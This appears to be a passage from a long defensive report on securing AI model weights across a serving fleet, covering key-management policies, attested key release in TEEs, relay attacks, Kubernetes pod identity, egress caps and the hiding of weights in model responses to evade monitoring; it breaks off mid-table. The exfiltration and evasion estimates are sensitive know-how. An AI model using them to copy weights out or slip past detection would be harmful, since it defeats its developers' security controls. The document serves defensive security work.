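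If the KMS in one region is down, a host there could send its wrapped key to the KMS in another region. The same wrapped copy works in both regions if they share a multi-Region key. Otherwise, the host needs a copy wrapped under the other region's key and permission to use that key.

Server-side encryption removes part of this choice. S3 requires the wrapping key to be in the same region as the bucket. When S3 copies files to another region, it unwraps their data keys and rewraps them under the destination's key, even if both regions have copies of the same multi-Region key.

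Supporters of this design also value central control over access. Google Cloud describes a central key service as one place where a company can audit and restrict access to data. On AWS, control is only partly centralised across regions. According to AWS's *Controlling access to multi-Region keys*, each regional copy of a multi-Region key has its own key policy, and the service doesn't synchronise these policies. A grant also applies to only one regional copy, but a role's policies apply in every region by default.

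The example company would therefore maintain one set of policies for the serving role and three key policies. If it removes the role from two key policies and forgets the third, hosts in the third region can still obtain the data key. Deployment software that applies the same policy in every region reduces this risk. Three policies are still far easier to keep consistent than keys distributed by hand to 5,000 hosts.

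### Separating key administrators from key users

AWS's *RBAC for Amazon KMS* recommends separating the permissions of *key users*, who can decrypt with a wrapping key but can't change its policy, from those of *key administrators*, who can change the policy but can't initially decrypt. Azure's server-side encryption has a similar division. A key vault administrator gives the storage account access to the key, and a storage administrator then sets up the encryption.

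The serving role should be a key user with very few rights. AWS's *Default key policy* says the console lets key users encrypt, decrypt and create data keys. Removing the permissions to encrypt and create data keys from the serving role stops a compromised host from wrapping keys for substitute weights.

The separation is weaker for administrators because they can edit the key policy to let themselves decrypt, as AWS warns. In AWS's example, the administrators' role contains a rule that forbids them to decrypt, and no other permission can override it. However, they could still authorise a colleague's role to decrypt.

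Keeping the wrapping keys in a separate AWS account is a better barrier. AWS notes that even the most privileged user in the hosts' account then can't edit the key policy. The administrator-account takeover that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe would fail unless that administrator account also controlled the key account.

AWS generally advises customers to begin by keeping keys in the same accounts as the data, unless they can explain why they need a central account. A company with a few keys that protect weights worth many millions of dollars has a good reason to use one. AWS says that central accounts can reduce the risk of administrators and users gaining more privileges than the company intended.

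The account that holds the keys also needs a careful key policy. By default, AWS lets an account's general access rules grant use of its keys, so anyone who can edit those rules can authorise decryption. Removing this default prevents that but can lock the company out of its keys. If the key policy gives access to only one person and the company deletes that person's user account, the company has to ask AWS to restore access.

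### What an attacker on an authorised host can do

A large part of the design's appeal is that it requires little of the host. To request a key, the host needs only ordinary software that can sign a web request. The same release process works for NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, including older models without confidential-computing features. The company also doesn't have to keep a list of approved software measurements, which could block key release if someone forgot to add an entry after a routine update to the serving program.

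The company accepts the risk that whoever controls an authorised host can obtain the key. If an attacker requests the key with the host's credentials, the signature is valid and the log entry looks like one from a restart. Anyone who can start another host with the serving role can also obtain the key.

Supporters can reply that withholding the key from this attacker would achieve little, because a host without a TEE already has readable weights in its memory.

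The reply is correct about that host, but the key gives the attacker an easier way to get the weights out. Copying the weights from memory means sending a terabyte out of the host, which the company may notice, whereas a 32-byte data key fits in almost any message. With the key, the attacker can decrypt ciphertext from any source, including a copy stolen from storage months earlier. The company can restrict downloads from the object store to its own network, but that doesn't affect copies that have already left, and an attacker on a serving host is already inside the network.

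## The case for releasing keys only to attested hardware and software

An identity check shows the KMS which role is requesting a data key, but not which program will handle the key. Supporters of attested release want the host to also prove what software it is running. The host sends an attestation to a key broker, which releases the key only if the attestation shows approved software running inside a TEE. An administrator with root access to the surrounding machine then gets only ciphertext.

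Withholding the key achieves little if the host can already read the weights in memory, so the release check has to be paired with a trusted execution environment (TEE), which protects that memory. Without a TEE, even approved software would load the weights into memory that root can read. The release check is still needed with a TEE, because otherwise an attacker could start their own program in one, request the key with stolen credentials, and have the program send the weights out.

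| Who asks for the key | Identity check only | Identity check and attestation |
|---|---|---|
| The approved serving program | Gets the key | Gets the key |
| Another program on the same host, outside the TEE | Gets the key if it can use the host's credentials | Gets nothing |
| An intruder who starts a server under the serving role with their own software | Gets the key | Gets nothing |
| An administrator with root on a host whose serving program runs in a TEE | Gets the key | Gets ciphertext |
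| An attacker who exploits a bug in the approved serving program | Gets the key | Can get the key |

Attestation doesn't help with a bug that lets an attacker break in after launch, because it describes the software at launch and a later break-in doesn't change that record. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design paper from the company Confidential AI, excludes such bugs from the attacks it addresses and assumes that nobody physically tampers with the machine. But it treats the company's own operators as untrusted, so the guarantees don't depend on how well those operators protect their accounts.

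A user with root on the physical host is outside the confidential VM, but a user with root inside the VM can read everything there, including the weights. A company that adopts attested release must therefore prevent its own engineers from logging in to the VM that serves the model.

### Origins of the proposal

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed extending this kind of protection from CPUs to accelerators. OpenAI wanted GPUs that could prove they were genuine and unmodified, and weights that stayed encrypted until they were loaded onto a GPU. Each GPU would also have a unique cryptographic identity, so that only authorised parties' GPUs could decrypt the weights. OpenAI called the technology "still nascent" and warned that GPU versions would probably have flaws, as the CPU versions had.

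If the example company encrypted its data key for each host in advance, it would have 5,000 wrapped copies to manage, with 500 new ones every day. A key broker avoids this by encrypting the key for a host when that host requests it.

RAND's 2024 report made a similar recommendation. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, summarised it as hardware that can decrypt weights for processing without ever letting the decrypted weights leave. RAND reserved its strictest demands for the top two of its five security levels, which it designed to withstand attackers up to the most capable nation-states. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it strongly recommends confidential computing at these levels, when available, and sets three conditions:

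- the TEE must include protection against physical attack
- the key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside the TEE
- the code in the TEE must be fixed in advance, audited and signed

In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference protocol for key release. The TEE sends the KMS the wrapped data key and an attestation containing a newly generated public key. The KMS verifies the attestation, unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key, and sends it back. Only the TEE can decrypt it, because only the TEE has the matching private key.

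RAND's report and this protocol are not fully independent support for the idea. Pattern Labs is now called Irregular, and the company says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

### An attested release on Kubernetes

NVIDIA has since published detailed reference architectures. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out twelve steps for Kubernetes. It assumes that a model provider's weights run on somebody else's machines, but one company can fill both roles. For the example company, the first four steps prepare the release:

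1. The company builds and signs the container image with its serving program.
2. It encrypts the weights and writes the key-release policy.
3. It registers the *reference values*, the measurements that the verifier will accept. They cover the operating system inside the VM, the rules for what may run there, the serving image, the state of the GPU and the target environment.
4. It prepares the cluster, including the firmware and a group of nodes whose GPUs support confidential computing.

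The other eight happen each time a serving pod starts:

5. Kubernetes assigns the pod to a suitable node.
6. Kata Containers, open-source software that gives each pod a small VM of its own, starts the pod in a confidential VM, and the hardware measures that VM.
7. A program inside the VM asks the key broker for the model key.
8. An attestation agent in the VM obtains a fresh nonce from the verifier and collects signed evidence about the CPU, the GPU and the software.
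9. The broker has an attestation service check the evidence against the reference values and the policy.
10. The broker sends the key into the VM over a secure channel.
11. The serving program reads the weights in protected memory.
12. It starts accepting requests.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains the exchange between the VM and the broker in more detail. The attestation service may pass part of the evidence to a service run by the chip's manufacturer, such as NVIDIA's own for GPUs. If the checks pass, the broker returns a token, which the agent uses to request a specific key. The broker can fetch that key from a KMS like the one in the previous section. The KMS then still checks an identity, but it is the broker's instead of the host's, so anyone who steals the broker's credentials can bypass attestation.

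A company can use open-source software for the attestation service and key broker instead of writing its own. Red Hat (2026) describes one such project, Trustee, which supplies both for this kind of deployment.

The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates and GPUs in an unapproved state. These checks can also block legitimate hosts. If a firmware update reached new hosts a day before anyone registered its reference values, none of the 500 replacement hosts the example company started that day would get a key, and the fleet would lose a tenth of its capacity.

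Attestation supplements the identity check. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for whole virtual machines, the broker verifies both the requester's identity and the attestation result. A thief who obtained the approved software image would still need the company's credentials to get a key.

### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the service that holds the wrapping key, including the cloud provider's own KMS and the company's own machines. The provider's KMS is the most convenient, but anyone who takes over the company's administrator account can edit the policy and remove the attestation requirement. Running the service on the company's own machines avoids that risk, but the company must then build it securely, protect a connection over an outside network and verify attestations correctly, all of which are difficult.

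The remaining choice is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND's top two levels effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage. The service can keep its keys in the TEE's encrypted memory, but then it has to run continuously. For example, Confidential AI's software by default runs one copy of its central attestation service, which holds the private key for the cluster's certificates only in memory. After a restart, the service creates a new key and every workload has to enrol again.

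For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a host needs to decrypt weights. This would suit a model that runs on a few stable machines. In the example fleet a replacement host needs the key every 173 seconds on average, so the KMS would almost never be offline.

### Why the evidence carries a nonce and a public key

The signature on a host's evidence still verifies after the host's software changes. An attacker could therefore record the evidence while the host ran approved software, replace the software, and send the recording to the broker. To prevent this, the broker chooses a new random value, called a nonce, for each request and accepts only signed evidence that contains it.

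The nonce doesn't stop a *relay*, in which the attacker obtains fresh evidence from a different machine. If host A runs the approved image in a TEE and server B runs the attacker's program, B can pose to A as the broker.

1. B asks the broker for the key and receives nonce n.
2. B passes n to A, and A returns signed evidence that contains n.
3. B forwards the evidence to the broker. The signature is genuine, the measurement is on the list and the nonce is fresh.
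4. The broker sends the data key to B.

An encrypted connection such as TLS makes no difference here, since B is at the other end of it.

To prevent the relay, A generates a temporary key pair inside its TEE and includes the public key in the evidence. The hardware's report has a small field for data that the software chooses, and A puts a hash of the nonce and the public key there:

- `E = Sign(H, m, hash(n, pk))`, where H is the chip's signing key, m the measurement and pk the public key
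- `R = Enc(pk, K)`, where K is the data key and R the broker's reply

If B forwards A's evidence now, B can't decrypt the reply, because only A has the private key. If B substitutes its own public key, the hash no longer matches, and B can't correct it without a new hardware signature.

The defence depends on what the approved software will sign. If a program outside the TEE could choose the contents of the report field, B could get A to sign a hash that includes B's public key, and the relay would work again. The software in the TEE must therefore generate the key pair itself and never accept one from a caller.

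In a variant of this defence, the TEE puts the public key of its TLS certificate in the evidence. The encrypted connection then ends at the machine that produced the evidence, so the broker can send the key over it directly. Asad and colleagues use this approach to connect attested programs in a cluster.

When the policy requires a GPU, the broker must also check that the CPU evidence and GPU evidence come from the same machine. Otherwise an attacker could combine a genuine CPU report with a report from a GPU in another machine. Confidential AI's verification software addresses this by tying the nonce in the GPU's evidence to the CPU's evidence.

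### The AWS version

On AWS, a company can get attested key release from the KMS it already uses. AWS's KMS can verify attestations from Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated VMs on an AWS server. The measurements are in numbered *platform configuration registers* (PCRs). As Trail of Bits explains, a key policy can require particular PCR values before allowing a caller to decrypt. The caller also needs ordinary AWS credentials. The KMS encrypts its reply with the public key from the attestation, so the server hosting the enclave can relay the reply but can't read it.

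AWS handles freshness differently from NVIDIA. The attestation document has a nonce field, but AWS KMS doesn't use it and instead checks that the document is at most five minutes old. An attacker on the server hosting the enclave can therefore reuse a document within that time. KMS still encrypts each reply with the enclave's public key, so the attacker can't obtain the data key this way.

Reusing a document can still help an attacker interfere with the enclave, because nothing ties the document to the rest of the request. An attacker who controls the network traffic could use a current attestation to request the wrong data key and pass the reply to the enclave. The attacker could also encrypt their own data key with the enclave's public key, which isn't secret. The enclave might then accept weights that the attacker encrypted. Trail of Bits advises starting the TLS connection inside the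 enclave and building Amazon's root certificate into the image, so the attacker can't impersonate the KMS.

A mistake in the key policy can cancel the protection. In an example from Trail of Bits, one policy statement lets an enclave decrypt only if it has a specific measurement, but AWS's default statement is still in place. Any role allowed to decrypt under the account's general rules can therefore do so without an attestation. A reviewer who reads only the statement about the enclave will think the key is safe.

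Trail of Bits also shows how to forbid everyone, including the company's own administrators, from changing a correct policy. This makes updates and repairs difficult, and AWS support can still restore the default policy. Trail of Bits adds that an AWS insider could in theory interfere, because the KMS probably encrypts its replies outside the hardware security modules.

The enclave runs on the CPU, so the weights still have to move from there to the accelerators. If an accelerator has no confidential-computing features, the weights reach it unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight".

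### Approving an image or a signer

The company must decide whether its policy allows only a single image or any image that a particular signer approves. On AWS, PCR0 identifies the exact enclave image, and PCR8 identifies the certificate used to sign it.

| | Policy names the image (PCR0) | Policy names the signer (PCR8) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a new serving image | Someone edits the key policy first | The company signs the image |
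| An old image with a known flaw | Gets no key once the company removes its hash | Still gets the key while the policy accepts the certificate |
| What an attacker would need | The right to edit the policy | The signing key |

Trail of Bits prefers PCR0 because it ties the key to specific code. With PCR8, ordinary releases don't require policy changes, so the company can restrict those changes to very few people, but it has to guard the signing key.

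The difference is large for a fleet that updates often. If the example company releases a new serving image every week, using PCR0 means adding the new hash to the key policies in three regions before each rollout and removing the old one afterwards, which comes to 312 policy edits a year. A company would automate these edits, and the automation would then have permanent permission to change who can decrypt the weights.

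A company can reduce the number of edits by keeping the attested program small. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets and works with many models. A new version of the model then doesn't change the measurement. This is harder if the attested image also contains the whole serving program, which developers revise constantly to make it faster.

With AWS's optional PCR3 condition, a policy can also require that the server had a particular AWS role when the enclave started. This stops an attacker from running a correctly signed image on their own server and having the key released to it. Without the condition, the enclave would still protect the key, but the attacker would have unlimited time to attack it through side channels, such as the timing of its operations.

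A measurement is only a hash, so the company needs a reason to trust the code behind it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical image. A reviewer can read the source, build the image independently, and compare its hash with the one in the policy. Every stage must be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the build machine could insert code that leaks the weights, and the company would then approve the altered image's measurement.

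### Why attesting a node does not identify a pod

Kubernetes creates a further difficulty because it decides what to run on a machine after the machine has started. If a whole Kubernetes node is one confidential VM, the attestation covers the operating system and the node's management software but not the containers that arrive later, so two pods on the same node produce the same attestation. Confidential AI points out that any pod on an approved node can then fetch any other pod's secrets if the broker checks only the launch measurements.

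Asking the Kubernetes control plane which pod is calling doesn't help, because whoever controls the cluster can misidentify pods. Releasing keys by service account has the same weakness.

Confidential AI built c8s, a version of Kubernetes for confidential VMs, to solve this. According to the documentation for an August 2026 release (*c8s*, 2026), a central service in a TEE keeps an *allowlist* of approved workloads. Each entry specifies the container images and the command that starts each one, and may grant access to particular secrets. Software on the node prevents unlisted containers from starting. When a pod requests the model key, the central service checks the pod's running containers and releases the key only if together they match a single entry that grants access to it.

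This check covers launch options as well as the container image, so the same serving image started with different options receives the encrypted weights but no key. An option could, for example, turn on debugging output that includes the weights. Requiring a single matching allowlist entry also stops an attacker from pairing the serving program with another approved container that could copy its secrets. Changes to the allowlist need a signature from the company's operator key, which the company can keep outside the cluster so that an intruder who controls Kubernetes can't approve a new workload.

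The identity this gives a pod is weaker than the node's attestation because the hardware signs the node's measurements, but ordinary software on the node reports which containers are in the pod. Confidential AI says that any process able to take over that software's network port could claim to be a pod it doesn't run. Its documentation also lists two gaps that matter for model weights. Until the company enters the measurements it expects, the certificates used inside the cluster work with any attested machine. The central service doesn't yet require GPU evidence before issuing a certificate.

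Giving each pod its own confidential VM, as NVIDIA's Kubernetes design does, separates pods from one another but doesn't automatically identify the containers inside them. NVIDIA's design is built on the open-source project Confidential Containers. *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) argues that the project's attestation covers the operating system inside the VM but not the container images or the pod's settings, so a verifier can confirm that a trusted Linux kernel is running but not what it is running.

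NVIDIA's list of reference values includes the workload image and the runtime policy, so its design calls for evidence about both. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, in its confidential containers documentation, warns against using the default policy in production. It tells users to disable at least the request type that would let a cluster administrator run commands inside the pod and read sensitive data. A pod with the default policy would still run in genuine confidential hardware, but the administrator would have the access that the design was meant to remove.

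A company that runs one model on each server can avoid most of this complexity by building the serving program into the VM image, as in NVIDIA's design for whole virtual machines. The launch measurement then covers the program along with the operating system. This approach would suit the example fleet, because each host loads the same model and runs no other workloads. The company gives up some of the convenience of Kubernetes, since every change to the serving program requires a new VM image and new reference values.

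### A signed release policy for each model

In all these designs, someone maintains the list of acceptable software. If one administrator can add to it, that person can approve a program that exports the weights. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software, proposes a format called the Weight Custody Manifest that requires two signatures. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published in September 2026.

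A manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the conditions for releasing their key, including the accepted measurements of the serving software and the hardware evidence that the broker must require. The *builder*, who made the model, and the *custodian*, who runs the key-release service, both sign the manifest. The broker checks each request using a nonce and a transport key, as described above. If the serving software has changed and its new measurement isn't in the manifest, the broker doesn't release the key.

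The broker must check that a manifest is the current one as well as that its signatures are valid. The company *pins* the manifest by recording its identity at the broker in advance, and the broker ignores any other manifest a caller sends. An attacker who presents last year's manifest, with looser rules and genuine signatures, therefore gets no key. This solves the problem of old headers in CryptoTensors.

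OPAQUE designed the format for companies that send their weights to customers' machines, where the builder and custodian can be different organisations. A company serving its own model could give the two signing keys to separate teams, so that no single employee could approve new serving software. This protection fails if any one person can change the broker's pinned manifest. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges a similar limit in its own design, which doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of the key-release service.

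Siddique also warns that an approved measurement doesn't mean the software is safe. If the approved program has a function for exporting weights, attestation will confirm that the program is unmodified, and the function will still work. The manifest can also require hosts to renew their permission periodically after the initial key release.

### Who uses attested release

As of October 2026, there was little public evidence that companies protect proprietary weights this way in production. Much of what companies have published describes designs, products for sale, and systems that use the same hardware for a different purpose.

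The documented production systems mainly protect users' data. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Apple, Google and Meta all run such systems, and treats better security for model weights as a further benefit of the architecture. Cohere sells a service that runs its language models in confidential VMs with attested NVIDIA GPUs. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* presents this as protection for customers' prompts and the model's responses. The customer's software checks the attestation before sending any data, whereas to protect weights, a key broker checks it before releasing a key.

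These systems still suggest that large companies can run attested machines as a regular service, including ones with GPUs, which OpenAI considered uncertain in 2024. They don't show how well a key broker performs with thousands of hosts that each load a terabyte of weights, or how often a wrong reference value would stop a fleet from growing.

The announcements are more directly relevant but give less evidence of actual use. NVIDIA names 14 partners for its architecture, mostly suppliers of hardware, software and hosting, but no model whose weights they protect. Confidential AI has released working code and illustrates it with a hypothetical licensing deal. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the Weight Custody Manifest as a developer preview, though OPAQUE says it has tried the key exchange on real confidential hardware.

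OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals and designs, but these don't show that either company has deployed them. OpenAI's *Hardware Platform Security Architect*, an undated job advertisement, is for someone to align new hardware with the company's "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". That suggests OpenAI is still interested in the approach, but doesn't show how far it has got. One writer's forecast, in the LessWrong essay, is a chance of about 70% that both companies will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. Companies have good reason to keep details of their weight security private, so they may use attested release without saying so.

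RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more demanding defense against the most dangerous attackers, using purpose-built sites with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. These sites are meant for RAND's highest security level. RAND says they could be built today with proven technology, but it recommends beginning detailed design and prototypes.

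## The case for putting other defences first

The example fleet has 5,000 machines with decrypted weights in memory, and an intruder who can read that memory doesn't need the data key, however strictly the company controls its release. A company with limited security staff might therefore do better to first limit who can reach those machines, what the software on them will export, and how much data can leave the building.

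This argument is about which defences to put in place first. It draws mostly on the advice and practice of RAND and Anthropic, which also support encryption and have published recommendations for confidential computing.

### What RAND puts first

RAND's 2024 report names eight urgent priorities for companies with the most advanced models:

- write a security plan aimed at preventing theft of the weights
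- move all copies of the weights onto a limited number of controlled and monitored systems
- reduce the number of people who may access them
- harden the interfaces to the model so that nobody can use them to extract weights
- set up a programme against insider threats
- build several layers of defence, in case some fail
- hire outside experts to attack the system as a realistic thief would
- use confidential computing to protect weights in use

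RAND doesn't say that the list is in order of importance. It describes the last item as harder to implement than the others, but says there is a strong industry consensus behind it. Encrypting stored files isn't on the list, perhaps because RAND chose measures that leading companies had not yet fully implemented.

The security levels give a clearer order. Each includes everything in the levels below it.

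| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures that bear on this debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | 256-bit encryption, with all keys in a KMS |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few storage locations, few people with access, hardened interfaces |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing, and hardware limits on all outgoing data |
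| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

RAND generally advises companies to implement each security level properly before spending on the next. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. If so, their next task would be to restrict people and interfaces, and attested key release would come later. Some experts RAND interviewed thought the level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker.

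However, RAND's advice only partly supports postponing attestation. RAND says a company that needs to climb several security levels within a few years should start on the slow measures early. The experts also overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step, although in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production.

RAND revised the report in June 2024, but only to add acknowledgments, correct formatting and extend the list of attacks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same framework to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, and defines five separate security levels for them.

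### Fewer copies, fewer people and narrower interfaces

An operator can't reduce the number of running copies without losing serving capacity, but it can delete copies that aren't used for serving, such as files left on the training cluster or in a researcher's directory. At level 3, RAND calls for keeping weights in a few centrally managed places, where employees can't make further copies on their own. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any copying of the full weights, though one approval can cover a fixed number of copies. The example company would need approvals that cover many copies, because it makes 500 a day just by replacing hosts.

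RAND also suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights under an output cap, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 copy them. Its experts disagreed sharply about such numbers. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

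Better interfaces ease the dispute, since a researcher who can work without reading the weights doesn't need permission to read them. For public serving, RAND recommends software that accepts only text and returns only the model's output. Functions that look harmless can export a model. For example, if a function returns the weight at a given position, someone can call it repeatedly until they have all the weights. RAND warns that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability tools, allow full access to the weights.

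Hardening also removes the export functions that attestation would let through. But it doesn't stop an attacker with root on a host without a TEE, so the company also needs a way to keep the weights from leaving.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the appeal of limiting outbound traffic. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. This holds even if the company didn't predict the method of attack.

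A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so the time to send it is that number divided by the connection speed. The table also shows a copy compressed to a sixteenth of its size, and a data key. The slowest rate is RAND's example limit for level 4, which allows data equal to 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year.

| Outbound rate | 1 TB of weights | Compressed to 62.5 GB | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|
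| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 5 seconds | Under a microsecond |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | Under a microsecond |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 6 days | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 12.7 kbit/s (5% a year) | 20 years | 15 months | 0.02 seconds |

The limit has to apply to the fleet's total traffic. If each host could send 1 Mbit/s, an attacker who controlled 100 hosts could send a different hundredth of the model from each and finish in 22 hours.

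Quotas for people add up in the same way. At level 3, RAND suggests that approved researchers might each take 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. Together, those accounts could remove 600 GB a year, far above the 1% a year that RAND gives as an example of a safe total. RAND also advises companies to assume that a model's useful content is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory. The example model would then have at most 100 GB of useful content, which 50 colluding or compromised accounts could remove in two months.

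Customers' own traffic makes it difficult to set tight limits on outbound data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a typical user of a text service receives 240,000 bits a day, about ten pages. At that rate, 1 Mbit/s would be enough for 360,000 users. A service with 100 million users would send 3 TB a day, three times the size of the example model, so a limit that allowed this traffic would also allow the whole model to leave in eight hours. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them both ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate use. Both groups could be right, because a service with few users can set a much tighter limit than one with many.

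*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes reducing legitimate outgoing traffic. Text generally compresses better than weights, so compressing responses allows a lower limit on outgoing data. In a stricter version, the most capable model sends out only a few bits to answer a weaker model's questions, and the weaker model writes the full response.

### Limits in practice

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" when it released its model Claude Opus 4. These limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights, and let security systems block traffic when unusual volumes suggest a theft. They were among more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to weights. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had significantly compromised its systems would find it very hard to get the weights out before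 someone noticed. The announcement gave no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Anthropic also found it useful that setting the limits made its staff work out which data was leaving and why.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a stricter draft design for RAND's top security level. It requires all systems that read the weights to sit in enclaves, with hardware that caps how much data leaves each one. Larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. A company can stay under the cap by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer. The draft acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, who may not endorse all of it.

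The draft can be this strict because its network has no connection to the outside world. The design is meant for companies that use their best models internally, especially to automate AI research. The example fleet serves the public, so it can't adopt the design as it stands.

### Hiding weights in ordinary responses

If the company inspects outgoing traffic and blocks anything that isn't a normal response, a thief can hide pieces of the weights in the responses themselves. Brown and colleagues model a thief who controls the serving machines, can read the plaintext weights, and collects the pieces through fake customer accounts. The theft takes T days:

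`T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)`

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each response that can carry hidden data. The estimate for a text service assumes a model of 1.8 trillion parameters (3.6 TB), 200,000 fake accounts and an s of one tenth. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, the theft has about a 0.25% chance of success. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size shortens the theft to 188 days and raises the chance of success to 83%. If the service also sends each user one image a day, stealing the compressed weights takes less than four days.

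The compression figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Brown and colleagues reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, close to the 1/32 compression in their scenario, it scored 48.4%. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they retrained much less, dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% even at 2.26 bits. They suggest that larger models may compress further, but for a 70-billion-parameter model they measured only the numerical error in the compressed weights, not the model's performance. A company setting a limit should still plan for tenfold compression or more, as RAND advises.

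Other checks can narrow the hidden channel. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a serving machine match an incoming request, so malware can't send data except in reply to one. It also studies *inference verification*, which checks whether the model would really have produced a given response. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) offers a statistical test that a company can apply after every response without accumulating false alarms. Some attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token went undetected for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a data key would take only about 8,500.

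Brown and colleagues also tested a way to trace stolen weights. In one layer, they hid a 128-bit mark recording where and when that copy was in use. They could still read the mark after further training, but didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. In a fleet where all hosts download the same encrypted files, each host would have to add its own mark after decryption, so a thief who decrypted the stored files with a leaked key would get weights without any host's mark.

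### The key as a way around the limit

The example model is about 31 billion times larger than its data key. Traffic limits protect weights because weights are large, so they offer almost no protection for the key. Some physical precautions have the same weakness. One of RAND's options for researchers is a sealed room with no network connection, which assumes that people can take out very little in their memory or on paper, but a 32-byte key is 64 characters in hexadecimal and fits on a slip of paper.

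With thousands of hosts receiving the key, a company has to consider the chance that at least one of them leaks it. If every encrypted copy is behind the same traffic limit as the hosts, a thief with the key still has to get a terabyte out. The limit on the serving fleet makes no difference if the thief has already copied the files from the object store or can reach a backup elsewhere.

This weakens the case for relying on traffic limits alone, but it isn't an argument against encryption. If the company had stored the files unencrypted, last year's thief would have had a working model immediately.

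### The reply from the other two views

Supporters of ordinary key release can point out that encryption helps most where traffic limits are least effective. A thief who downloads one extra copy of the example model adds only 0.2% to the 500 TB that replacement hosts load each day, so volume alone is unlikely to reveal the theft. A cap low enough to prevent it would also stop the fleet from replacing hosts. Encrypting the files makes the stolen copy unreadable and adds one key request per host. It also protects every backup of the encrypted files, including forgotten ones. Since encryption takes little money or staff time, the company doesn't need to finish its work on people and interfaces first.

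Attestation is harder to fit into the same budget, and the dispute over which defence to put first matters more there. Its supporters would say that traffic limits only slow down a thief who already has the weights, whereas a working TEE prevents a thief from getting them. If an attacker breaks into the approved serving program, the TEE no longer helps, but a cap on outgoing data can still delay the theft. Thiergart and colleagues ask for accelerators that can attest to their state and keep weights hidden from the host, as well as a hardware cap that still holds if those protections fail.

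RAND requires two independent layers of defence at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5, and counts a layer as independent only if it would hold after all the others had failed. Encryption and a traffic limit on the serving hosts don't fully meet that standard, because a thief with a leaked key can get around both if the ciphertext is available elsewhere. The example company could come closer to meeting it by restricting which networks can download from its object stores and backups, so that a thief with the key would still have to move the files past a traffic limit.

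## Where the weights are finally decrypted, and who can read them there

Every serving host ends up with plaintext weights in accelerator memory, but the company can choose how early to decrypt them on the way there. The earlier it decrypts them, the more people and programs can read them, and the more likely the operating system is to leave copies behind. Even a strict key broker provides little protection if the host then saves the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk.

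### Five places to decrypt

The storage service can decrypt the files before it sends them, as with server-side encryption. A *download agent*, a helper program that fetches files before the serving program starts, can decrypt them and write them to the host's disk. The serving program can decrypt them in its own memory, either on an ordinary host or inside a confidential VM. In principle, the accelerator can decrypt them too. The table does not cover an attacker who has broken into the serving program.

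| Where decryption happens | Who can then read the weights | Copies that may stay behind |
|---|---|---|
| Storage service | Possibly the provider's storage administrators; anyone who can read a cache on the route; root on the host | Files in caches and on the host's disk; page cache |
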